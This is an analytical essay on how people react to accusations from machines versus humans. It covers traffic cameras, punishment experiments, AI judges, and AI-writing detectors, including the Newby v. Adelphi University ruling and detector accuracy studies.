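A traffic camera does the kind of task that people seem fairly willing to leave to software. It checks conduct against a fixed standard, such as a speed limit, and doesn't have to judge whether someone is honest. A police officer could do the same job at the same junction, so drivers can compare being accused by a person with being accused by a machine, and some prefer the machine.

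### How a camera accuses a driver

In a typical scheme, a sensor detects a car speeding or crossing the line after the light turns red, and triggers a camera. Software reads the number plate, and a vehicle register supplies the owner's name and address. The authority then posts a notice demanding a fine. If an employee checks the photograph before the notice is sent, the camera's output is only a flag, but otherwise it is already the accusation. The owner can pay, contest the notice or, in some places, name whoever was driving.

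Such a notice gives the accused more information to check than Horizon's shortfalls gave sub-postmasters. It states the offence, the time and the place, and often includes the photograph, so a driver can compare these details with her memory. But the photograph shows a car, and the notice goes to its owner, who may have lent the car to someone else. As with the sub-postmasters' repayments, paying the fine does not show that the owner agrees with it.

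Officials still decide how strict a camera is. ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* describes how the city's programme began in 2003, after a 30-day trial recorded some 4,500 red-light violations, and grew to close to 300 locations. The most recent expansion came mainly from lowering the speed at which drivers get a ticket, without adding cameras.

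The city has roughly equal numbers of speed cameras in Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but 38% of speed-camera tickets went to residents of majority-Black ZIP codes, which have 27% of the population, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Support for Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (2022). Nobody knows the race of the people ticketed. The figures also cannot show whether the cameras, the drivers or the roads cause the disparity, though ProPublica quotes a comment blaming badly designed streets.

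Other researchers disagree about what such disparities mean. *The Policy of Enforcement* matched red-light camera records to census data and found that minorities received more tickets than their share of the population around the junctions would suggest. But the violators' racial make-up was in line with that of the areas where they lived, which suggests that the people living near a junction are the wrong comparison group. Gipson Rankin and Moses (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, focus more on the burden, arguing that cameras take money from Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods under the guise of law enforcement. Sutton and Tilahun, in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, add that the structure of fines and fees may also reinforce inequality.

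### Who prefers a camera to a police officer

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, asked whether people's views of a red-light camera depend on the race of the police. They drew on the theory of representative bureaucracy, according to which citizens view a public service more favourably when its staff share their background. Respondents read an invented news story about a city choosing between an officer and a camera for a dangerous junction, with a photograph of either two Black officers or two white ones. The conference abstract *Humans or Machines*, which appears to describe an earlier plan for the same experiment, specifies that the two options cost the same.

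Among Black respondents, 59% of those shown a photograph of white officers preferred the camera, compared with 43% of those shown Black officers. On a measure that also included fairness, the figures were 69% and 45%. The photograph made no significant difference among white respondents. These results come from Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French summary of the study.

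Black respondents who saw white officers were also more worried about searches, which a camera cannot carry out. About 36% of them ranked the likelihood of a search among their two most important considerations in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. *Speeding into the Future*, a law-journal article, cites a study in which Black drivers were 115% more likely than white drivers to be searched during a traffic stop.

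These percentages rest on few people. Of the study's 394 respondents, 116 were Black, and if they were split evenly between the two photographs, the 16-point difference in preference amounts to about nine people. A later experiment on government decisions in general found a weaker effect. People, especially members of racial minorities, preferred officials from minority groups to AI. When the official came from outside their own group, members of racial minorities had no clear preference between the official and the AI. So losing their reason to prefer the human may not make them prefer a machine.

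Support for traffic cameras also depends on how officials present them. Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, called the cameras' introduction botched, as it was marked by bribery scandals in cities such as Chicago. She thought that talk of reducing racial profiling and contact with police would win over opponents. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports that support did rise when people heard about cameras as a way to limit contact with police.

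These people all gave opinions about cameras without facing a fine. Alston and Owens (2023) put participants' money at risk in *Does Black and Blue Matter*, but their experiment involved no machine. Participants imagined driving through a real but unnamed American city with a 45 mph limit. They earned more for driving faster and paid a fixed fine if they got a ticket, and the chance of a ticket depended on the city's actual ticketing records. The researchers varied whether the police force and the city were mostly white.

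White participants drove at about 49 mph on average, and faster where the police did not resemble the population. Black participants drove at about 46 mph everywhere, although they were willing to pay 167% more than white participants to learn a police force's racial make-up. In a follow-up survey, Black respondents expected Black officers to treat Black drivers better than white officers would. Alston and Owens conclude that such expectations may not directly affect behaviour when money is at stake. Similarly, a Black driver who prefers a camera to a white officer may contest the camera's notice as often as the officer's.

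### Choosing one's own punisher

One economics experiment let people who had broken a rule choose who would punish them, then fined them real money. It used a public-good game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if everybody pays in, but each member gains by holding back while the others pay.

Each group had four contributors and an outside observer, and the groups changed in every one of the 20 rounds. A contributor received 200 points a round, worth €0.037 each, and could pay in any part of them:

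income = 200 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contribution

If all four paid in everything, each ended up with 400 points. If one paid nothing while the other three paid in full, that person had 500 and the others 300. The rule was to contribute all 200, and everyone who gave less lost points. Violators chose whether the computer or the observer would punish them, under one of three sets of conditions:

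- A single published table fixed the penalty, so the computer and the observer would impose the same one. Someone who contributed 100 lost 95 points.
- There were two tables, one mild and one severe. Someone who contributed 100 lost either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked a table at random, and the observer chose one.
- Contributors knew only that they would lose some points.

Breaking the rule lost a player points even under the mild table. Someone who contributed 100 while the others gave everything would have 450 points before the penalty and 355 after it, compared with 400 for obeying. Average contributions were still only about 160 to 166 points.

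Violators preferred the computer when they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be and when their violation was serious. The version with two tables helps to explain why. On average, the computer took 122.5 points from someone who had contributed 100, halfway between the two penalties. Violators who thought the observer would pick the mild table more than half the time could expect to lose fewer points by choosing her. Choosing the computer therefore suggests that a violator expected a person to be harsh, or disliked being at another person's mercy enough to accept a larger expected loss.

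The severe table always took 55 points (about €2) more than the mild one, so someone who contributed nothing stood to lose no more from the choice of table than someone who contributed 190. If serious violators still favoured the computer in this version, it was most likely because they expected the observer to be angrier with them. In the version with no table, they may instead have feared a much larger penalty.

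Participants then rated how fair their punishment was. Ratings for the computer and the observer were similar except in the version with two tables, where people rated a mild penalty as fairer when the observer had chosen it than when the computer had landed on it by chance (p = 0.0002). They also rated the observer's mild penalties as fairer in this version than in either of the others. The amount taken cannot explain the gap between observer and computer, because both used the same mild table. An observer who picks the mild table when she could have picked the severe one shows mercy, but a computer that lands on it by chance does not, and an observer with a fixed table cannot.

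These ratings are limited because participants rated only the punisher they had chosen. People who picked the observer may have been more trusting from the start, or more grateful when the choice turned out well. The observers were themselves reluctant to hand the punishment over to the computer, and became more willing when they had no say over its severity. People seem to value having discretion themselves, but to be wary of someone else's discretion when they have done something wrong.

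### AI judges and the value of a hearing

In court, people may want the discretion that the serious violators avoided. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments about John Smith, a fictional 25-year-old who always lost. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read one of three cases, in which John was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens, refused bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the text described both as highly competent.

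The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Some readers learned that anyone could follow the reasoning step by step on a flowchart, and others learned that it was too complex to describe simply. Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The gap did not differ significantly between the three cases, although a refund depends on whether a smudge exists and sentencing depends on how much blame someone deserves. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.31.

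The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 participants. The gap between the human and the AI was 0.58, and holding a hearing and reasoning understandably each added about 0.29. An AI that did both was therefore about level with a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a better procedure can make up for the machine's disadvantage.

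It did not make the AI as acceptable as a human who follows the same procedure. The averages implied by the researchers' analysis of the second experiment show this for the hearing:

| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Human advantage | 0.52 | 0.65 | |

The hearing seemed to help the human more than the machine, though the difference was not statistically significant. A hearing can therefore make up for the machine's disadvantage when the alternative is a rushed official who hears nobody, which may describe many traffic and benefit cases. This is a weaker argument for replacing a judge who already holds hearings.

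Chen and colleagues also asked why readers preferred the human. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the judge's understanding of John's perspective for 12%, and John's chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If they are roughly right, people might accept an AI judge more readily once it had a visible record of deciding cases correctly.

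Reasons that address the individual case may do more than a hearing to narrow the fairness gap between human and machine decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 Germans imagined decisions about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. Some decisions came with no reason, and some with only a reference to "applicable regulations" or an abstract rule. Others explained how the rule applied to that person, or what would have had to be different for another result. These individual reasons raised fairness ratings for both human and machine decisions, but more for machine decisions, and in some cases effectively closed the gap.

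### When the decision goes against you

*For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) found the opposite preference in six experiments with 2,794 people. Participants took the part of an employee whose case went to either a human resources manager or an AI system. When the decision favoured them, they rated the two about equally fair. When it went against them, they rated the AI as fairer, by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale among 177 students in Asia and by 0.53 among 421 American adults. In both of these experiments the case was a dispute with a colleague, over credit for a project and a job offer in one and over a bonus in the other.

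In two further experiments, which are closer to an accusation, an employee had caused a crash while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and a manager or an AI imposed no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. People judged the AI's decision fairer than the manager's, and accepted it more readily, only when the penalty was dismissal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, whose own experiment appears below, cite a similar finding by Araujo and colleagues that people judged algorithmic decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

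If people judged a decision only by whether it favoured them, they would resent a human and a machine equally for the same bad result. Choi and Chao argue that a bad result makes people look harder at who produced it, and that they credit AI with having no emotions. In another experiment, 218 students clicked on dots as fast as they could. All were then told, supposedly by an AI or a research assistant, that their practice round was unsatisfactory and they had to do five more. They rated the AI as fairer, and this was associated with seeing it as unemotional. Seeing it as objective did not significantly explain their later performance. Students who felt fairly treated also scored higher in the final round, but they rated fairness after that round, so a good score may have made them more forgiving.

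The last experiment tested whether a warning would change people's minds. Some of the 1,092 participants who lost a bonus to an AI's decision also read that algorithms can learn the biases of the managers whose decisions they copy. The researchers concluded that this removed the AI's advantage over the manager. Their statistical coding, however, compared each group with the average of all three groups rather than with the manager. The AI scored 0.14 points above that average and the AI with the warning 0.01 above it, which puts the manager 0.15 below. The AI's advantage was therefore about 0.29 without the warning and 0.16 with it. The warning may have roughly halved the advantage, but the 0.13 difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be chance.

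Chen and colleagues and Choi and Chao both studied people who lost, but got opposite results. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues compared the machine with a judge, an outsider with a duty to be neutral, while Choi and Chao compared it with a manager, who works with the people in the dispute and may have favourites. The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked whether the procedure was fair. Choi and Chao combined ratings of how fair, impartial and unbiased the decider was, and people tend to see machines as impartial and unbiased.

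Readers in the first case were also reading about John's misfortune, whereas Choi and Chao's participants imagined their own. This difference probably matters less. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want a procedure for a decision about themselves and for decisions about the public, their preferences hardly differed. But no one was told the outcome, and a personal case may feel different because the person has lost.

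### How much human involvement people want

Software often advises an official who makes the final decision. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), 1,598 Americans each rated the fairness of one of four arrangements in three settings. The decision-maker was a human alone, a human who used an algorithm but always did a separate analysis before deciding, a human who usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes checked it, or an algorithm alone with no possibility of override. In the policing setting, the task was to predict the risk of violent crime in different parts of a city.

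| Who decides | Predictive policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, human always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

In policing, people rated a human alone and an algorithm alone as equally fair. The algorithm's rating was slightly lower than in the other settings, but the human's was lower by about half a point or more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the human's lower rating may reflect distrust of the police after repeated abuses and the murder of George Floyd in 2020. As in Miller and Keiser's study, how the machine compares with officers depends on what people think of the officers.

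People most wanted an algorithm whose work a human always redoes. That arrangement saves no labour, so offices with many cases are likely to drift towards having the human check only sometimes. People rated occasional checking about the same as a human alone, except in school admissions, where they rated it lower. Constant checking appealed to people partly because they thought it more accurate. Perceived accuracy did not explain their dislike of fully automated decisions, since they thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as a human alone. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' estimate that accuracy accounts for much of the gap.

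Predictive policing also accuses no particular person, since it marks an area as risky. Residents may never learn that their area was marked, but someone whose street gets more patrols could still feel accused.

### Real penalties and imagined ones

Participants lost something as a result of the decision in only two of the experiments that compared a machine with a human, and the losses were small in both.

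| Experiment | What participants stood to lose | Which decider did better |
|---|---|---|
| Public-good game | Up to 250 points (€9.25) in the version with two tables | Computer, when the penalty was uncertain and the violation serious |
| Dot-clicking task by Choi and Chao | Time for five extra practice rounds | AI rated fairer |
| Other five experiments by Choi and Chao | Nothing (imagined bonus, job offer or dismissal) | AI rated fairer after the worst outcome |
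| Miller and Keiser | Nothing (invented news story) | Camera, among Black respondents who saw white officers |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing (John Smith's cases) | Human rated fairer |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Nothing (described procedures) | Level in policing, human ahead elsewhere |
| Henning and Langenbach | Nothing (described decisions) | Human ahead, unless the machine gave individual reasons |

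In the game, everyone who faced punishment had broken the rule and knew it. The employee in the crash scenario had been speeding. So the evidence that people prefer a machine comes largely from guilty people, real or imagined, who are choosing how to receive a penalty they more or less expect. None of these experiments tested how an innocent person responds to a machine that has the facts wrong. The nearest case is the dot-clicking task, where everyone got the bad verdict whatever their score, but the students could not have known this.

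### Why people might prefer the machine

Impartiality is the most common explanation for preferring a machine, and it fits the evidence on race best. Black respondents favoured the camera mainly when the officers were white, which is what we would expect if they were comparing the risk of bias. Choi and Chao's participants also credited the AI with a lack of emotion. But impartiality cannot explain the result of the public-good game, where the observer met different people anonymously each round and had little basis for personal prejudice. People also don't always give a machine credit for being fair. In the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, they judged an unbiased algorithm's assessments about as favourably as those of a human who was biased against women.

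Another possibility is that people want to avoid an accuser who has the discretion to be harsh. This explains why violators in the game chose the computer when the penalty was not fixed, and why the worst violators did so most. It also explains why they rated a merciful observer so highly, since they had doubted they would get mercy. On this account, people object to discretion only when they expect it to be used harshly. A driver rushing to hospital would want an officer who can listen and let her go, while a driver with no excuse might prefer a fixed fine by post. Removing officers altogether would suit the second driver but harm the first, unless the authority offered another way to hear excuses.

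Discretion explains less about Choi and Chao's results, because their AI also had a choice of penalties and participants still favored it over a manager when it dismissed someone. They may have assumed that a machine given the same facts would always reach the same answer, so its dismissals seemed to follow a rule rather than reflect a personal decision, as a manager's would.

People may also accept a camera's accusation because they can see the evidence. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this in a general way, since understandable reasoning raised ratings for AI judges, but it raised ratings for human judges about as much. In Miller and Keiser's study, the camera would have taken the same photographs whichever officers appeared in the story, yet preferences still shifted. In the public-good game, nobody disputed how much a person had contributed in any of the three sets of conditions,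 yet the preference for the computer still depended on how uncertain the penalty was. People may need clear evidence before they will consider a machine, without that being the reason they prefer it.

Photographs are less conclusive when cameras take on harder tasks. A red-light camera records where a car was and what colour the light showed. Newer cameras use image recognition to look for a phone in a driver's hand or an unfastened seat belt, and a driver scratching her ear can look much like one making a call. A photograph reassures people about a speeding fine, but in these cases people dispute what the photograph shows. An experiment could test how the photograph affects people's reactions by sending them the same accusation from a camera or an officer, with a clear photograph, an ambiguous one or none, and including people who had done nothing wrong.

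## AI-writing detectors and the case of Newby v. Adelphi University

A plagiarism checker can show an accused student the matching text, much as a speed camera provides a photograph, while an AI-writing detector gives her only a number. Many universities get both from Turnitin, which added a detector to its plagiarism software in 2023. A result from either program can lead to a charge of cheating.

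### What each program lets the accused check

A plagiarism checker compares an essay with published material and earlier student papers, and marks the passages that match. Its report lists the source of each match, so anyone can compare the two texts without having to trust the software. A student may find that she forgot the quotation marks, or that the match is a quotation she cited properly. A match shows only that two texts overlap, and a person still has to judge whether the overlap breaks a rule. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, therefore goes slightly too far when it writes that such a tool can establish that someone plagiarised and from where.

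A chatbot usually composes new sentences, so there is no original in the bank to match. A detector has to work from the style of the essay instead. One method measures how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the essay and gives each word a probability, p, based on the words before it. For an essay of n words,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

The perplexity would be 4 if the model gave every word a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gave every word one in fifty. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text. The research group Epoch AI contrasts this approach with that of Pangram, a newer detector that does not use perplexity. Pangram's developers trained a neural network to tell human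 writing from AI writing, then repeatedly retrained it on the human texts it had mistaken for AI.

Either method produces a score, and the detector flags a text whose score is above some threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, point out that the companies do not disclose their thresholds. Steptoe describes a typical score as the likelihood that AI wrote the paper, but Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the text AI wrote. A Turnitin score of 100% means that the software classified all of the text as AI writing, not that the classification is certain.

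A student cannot check any of this against a source, because the software examined only her own essay. According to Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University asked for the evidence behind a score of 84%, and the university sent him a copy of his essay, identical to the AI report but without the highlighting.

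Knowing which features can raise a score doesn't help an accused student much either. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that such features include the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas grouped in threes, but that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece. A student who explained every dash would therefore still not have rebutted the score. Pangram concedes that its software can't explain its judgments as human experts can.

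### What happened to Orion Newby

Orion Newby, who has autism, entered Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024 and joined its Bridges programme for autistic students. In November he submitted an essay for a World Civilization course after getting help from a Bridges tutor. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. Marber (2026) describes what followed in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judgment that resolved the dispute.

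On 20 November, Oelze met Newby and asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct prose and also generate it. In his court petition, Newby says he denied it. In a report filed the same day as the meeting, Oelze wrote that Newby told him AI had not fabricated the essay but that he did use Grammarly. The report went to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, and gave Turnitin's score of 100%. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, a local news story, the report included no details of how the software had arrived at that figure.

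Newby sent Lacombe written objections. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly, and both had given a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December, Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or he would not be able to register for courses. The penalty was officially "nondisciplinary", but Newsday reported that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

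Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say he had thought Lacombe's team would consider the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to write back and say he disagreed. Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser of his choice. Two days later, Lacombe, who had issued the decision, refused the appeal. He said a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence met the university's standards.

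Newby sued in July 2025. He argued that his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them had influenced his writing style, and that the detector was not accurate enough. Adelphi asked the judge to dismiss the case and, in court papers quoted by Newsday, called the detector "reliable, accurate and an important tool".

### What the court decided

New York courts interfere little with how private universities discipline students. Justice Randy Sue Marber had to decide only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it had substantially followed its own rules. On 28 January 2026, Marber ruled for Newby on both.

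Marber held that the finding against Newby was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" because Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested. Marber also found the procedure unfair. Newby had not had the adviser that Adelphi's code of conduct promised accused students, Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors, and the appeal was not meaningful because it went to the official who had made the decision. Marber annulled the finding, ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record and cancelled the penalty, but did not order the tuition refund Newby had requested.

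Newby's record is now clear, and he told Newsday that he finally had his name cleared, but Marber did not decide whether he wrote the essay himself or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. Marber faulted Lacombe for ignoring the results from ZeroGPT and Grammarly's detector, though nobody had established that either was more reliable than Turnitin's. An official who considered those results and explained why Turnitin's deserved more weight might have met that objection.

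The finding that the accusation had no valid basis depends heavily on one reading of the email. Oelze wrote that he had expected somebody else to decide, not that he had changed his mind about the essay. Without the email, the university would have had a stronger case on this point, though the faults in its procedure would have remained.

Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) argues that the facts should have been easy to establish, since the university could have interviewed the tutors and examined the files Newby used to write the paper. It suggests that Adelphi did less because it regarded the matter as nondisciplinary. If so, the university investigated less thoroughly because the penalty was mild, even though the finding would have counted against Newby in any later case.

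The student lost in Yang v. Neprash, in which a human made the accusation. The University of Minnesota had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam, and he sued university officials. Nobody relied on a detector. His professor thought the answers didn't match his earlier style and contained ideas the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed his complaint in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Steptoe offers the two cases as a lesson about relying too heavily on detectors. But the cases differ in procedure as well as in who made the accusation, and both courts focused on procedure.

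### How accused students respond

Few accused students go to court, but many post about the accusation on Reddit, an online discussion forum. Gorichanaz (2023), in *Accused*, collected 49 threads that accused college students had started between December 2022 and June 2023. Eleven of the students said they had used ChatGPT, and 38 said the accusation was false. Of the 25 who named a detector, 15 named Turnitin, six ChatGPT itself and four GPTZero.

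Gorichanaz found five themes in the discussions:

- a legalistic stance, in which students treated the accusation like a court case;
- the power of universities as gatekeepers to a livelihood, which made the stakes feel very high;
- trust, and the feeling that teachers trusted software more than students;
- uncertainty over what counts as cheating, for instance when a student has ChatGPT rephrase her own ideas;
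- the need for new kinds of assessment.

The legalistic stance is the most informative about how people contest a score. Commenters told students to get everything in writing, escalate to a dean, and "deny, deny" whether or not they were guilty, because an instructor can rarely prove that AI wrote something. They thought notes, outlines and a document's version history were the best evidence. Many students had none of these, and commenters advised them to record their screens in future. Others suggested running the instructor's own writing through the detector, hoping it would be flagged. One student worried that having run an essay through a detector would itself look like a sign of guilt.

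These responses suggest that students could dispute the accusation by attacking detectors in general or offering evidence of how they had written their essays, but could not dispute the score itself or say why the software had flagged their particular essay. The advice to deny everything also makes an innocent student's denial less useful, because a guilty student will say the same.

The sample cannot show how common false accusations are. Gorichanaz describes 78% of the students as falsely accused, but he relies on their own accounts. People who feel wronged are probably more likely to post, and over half of the threads came from the forum about ChatGPT. He told Drexel University's *In the Age of ChatGPT* that the sample was relatively small and that later research should look beyond English-language conversations on Reddit. The posts also date from the first months of detectors, when some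 teachers asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay, which it had no way to determine.

Two larger studies of Reddit found similar resentment. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 posts by students who said they had been falsely accused, about 90% of them negative. Those posts drew about 45 comments each, while 118 posts by teachers who believed they had caught cheats drew about 12 each. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), detection and false accusations made up 10.8% of the discussion, and students wrote all of the most popular posts about detection. Other Reddit users thus seem to pay more attention to the accused than to the accusers, though they read only one side's account of each case.

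Guy Curtis and Amanda White measured distress more directly, in a study they summarised for the University of Technology Sydney. In 2024, they asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal investigation for academic misconduct. Twenty-two said yes and filled in a standard questionnaire about the depression, anxiety and stress they had felt during the investigation. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety, a level found in roughly the top 2% of the general population. Half reported severe symptoms of depression. Only three of the 22 were in the normal range on all the measures.

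Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause, because these scores were far above those of more than 1,000 students who had not been investigated. The evidence is weaker than their confidence implies. Student Voice AI's *Students recalled severe distress during misconduct proceedings* (2026) notes that 22 people's recollections of how they felt cannot establish a cause or a national rate. The allegations were not limited to AI, and not all the students were innocent. Some said the process had taught them how to cite properly. The survey also did not compare software with human accusers, so it shows how hard an investigation can be, whoever or whatever started it. An earlier study that Gorichanaz cites found similar results among students suspected of buying essays, including those who had done so.

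### How teachers and editors treat a score

Companies that make AI-writing detectors usually describe the score as a flag. Turnitin warns that its AI report may be wrong and should not be the only basis for action against a student. Gorichanaz found that most instructors in the threads he studied asked for a meeting first, but that students generally took the invitation as an accusation. The distinction between a flag and an accusation may therefore matter less to students than to the institution.

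It can also leave nobody responsible for deciding. In Newby's case, Oelze thought he was passing a suspicion to an office that would judge it independently. Lacombe then notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Each seems to have relied on the other, at least until the appeal, and the only firm evidence that passed between them was Turnitin's score.

Detectors may also make teachers more willing to accuse. Gorichanaz cites research from before ChatGPT in which more than 40% of instructors had ignored cheating they detected, partly because convincing evidence was hard to gather and they feared a legal challenge. A detector's score takes seconds to obtain and looks like evidence. Perhaps the closest comparison is von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detector experiment, in which participants who paid for the detector's judgments repeated 85% of its accusations. But most evidence about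 teachers comes from individual cases and from the students they accused. A useful experiment would show instructors the same essay with a detector's flag, a colleague's suspicion or neither, and record whether they report the student.

Bergin reports that internal documents at Australian Catholic University listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed around a quarter of referrals, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicated that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone.

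Several students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence. Staff asked some for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended. The paramedic student objected that the staff were not police, but said that when the alternative is paying to repeat a unit, "you just do what they want". A nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on one.

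Unlike universities, editors can reject a piece of writing without accusing anybody. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not use detectors to screen manuscripts, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but she may never learn that software played a part, and so have no chance to contest it. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, knew that several detectors had flagged her sample only because a prospective client told her. The client said this had not decided the matter. McGraw let it go because the job was minor, but she now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing seem more human.

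### How accurate detectors are now

The most quoted statistic about detectors is out of date. In 2023, researchers ran 91 essays by people taking TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them as AI-written. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do (2026) gives the usual explanation that people writing carefully in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, so their prose is more predictable. Do, who founded an education-technology company, still treats the finding as a guide to current tools, although newer detectors make far fewer errors on human writing, as the table shows.

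| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | By GPTZero | By Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 (threshold 0.5) | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 versions | 495 passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2026 | 306 research abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Desai and colleagues, 2026 | 9,687 English documents | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

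The third row comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). One co-author of the second paper works for Pangram's developer, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, reached similar conclusions.

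A detector that makes no mistakes on n independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, which is 0.6% for Epoch AI's test and 0.03% for Desai and colleagues'. The texts also differ from student work. Epoch AI used well-known authors, and Jabarian and Imas used novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. The 61% figure no longer describes good detectors, but neither of these two tests looked specifically at second-language students, so they don't show that the gap has closed completely.

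Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, reports that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the wholly human ones but did much worse at estimating how much AI writing a mixed essay contained. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only a verdict of "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted. A teacher who treats any sign of AI as a flag will therefore get much less accurate results than those in the headline figures.

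The largest remaining problem is writing that a student composed and then improved with AI. Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to refine human abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The paper calls these light edits and treats them as a stand-in for permitted help, which is debatable because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, not just correct grammar. Many courses would prohibit this. Where it is allowed, a detector could correctly flag AI wording even though the student had broken no rule by using it.

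They then ran the AI-written and AI-refined texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and the two detectors missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to a different humanizer, so the result probably depends on which versions of the humanizer and detector are used. Epoch AI found that asking a model to imitate a particular author let 10–18% of AI passages evade detection. A student who disguises AI-written work thus runs less risk of being flagged than an honest student who has a chatbot tidy her paragraphs and doesn't disguise the result.

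### Switching detectors off, and the case for keeping them

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. Turnitin had reported a false positive rate of about 1%, and at that rate up to 750 of the some 75,000 papers Vanderbilt ran through its software in 2022 could have been wrongly flagged. Australian Catholic University dropped the detector in March 2025, after internal documents had recorded problems with it for more than a year. *AI Cheating Concerns Escalate in Australian Universities*, an article on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, reports that other universities have abandoned or limited such tools, including Macquarie University in 2023, the Australian National University in 2024 and Curtin University from January 2026.

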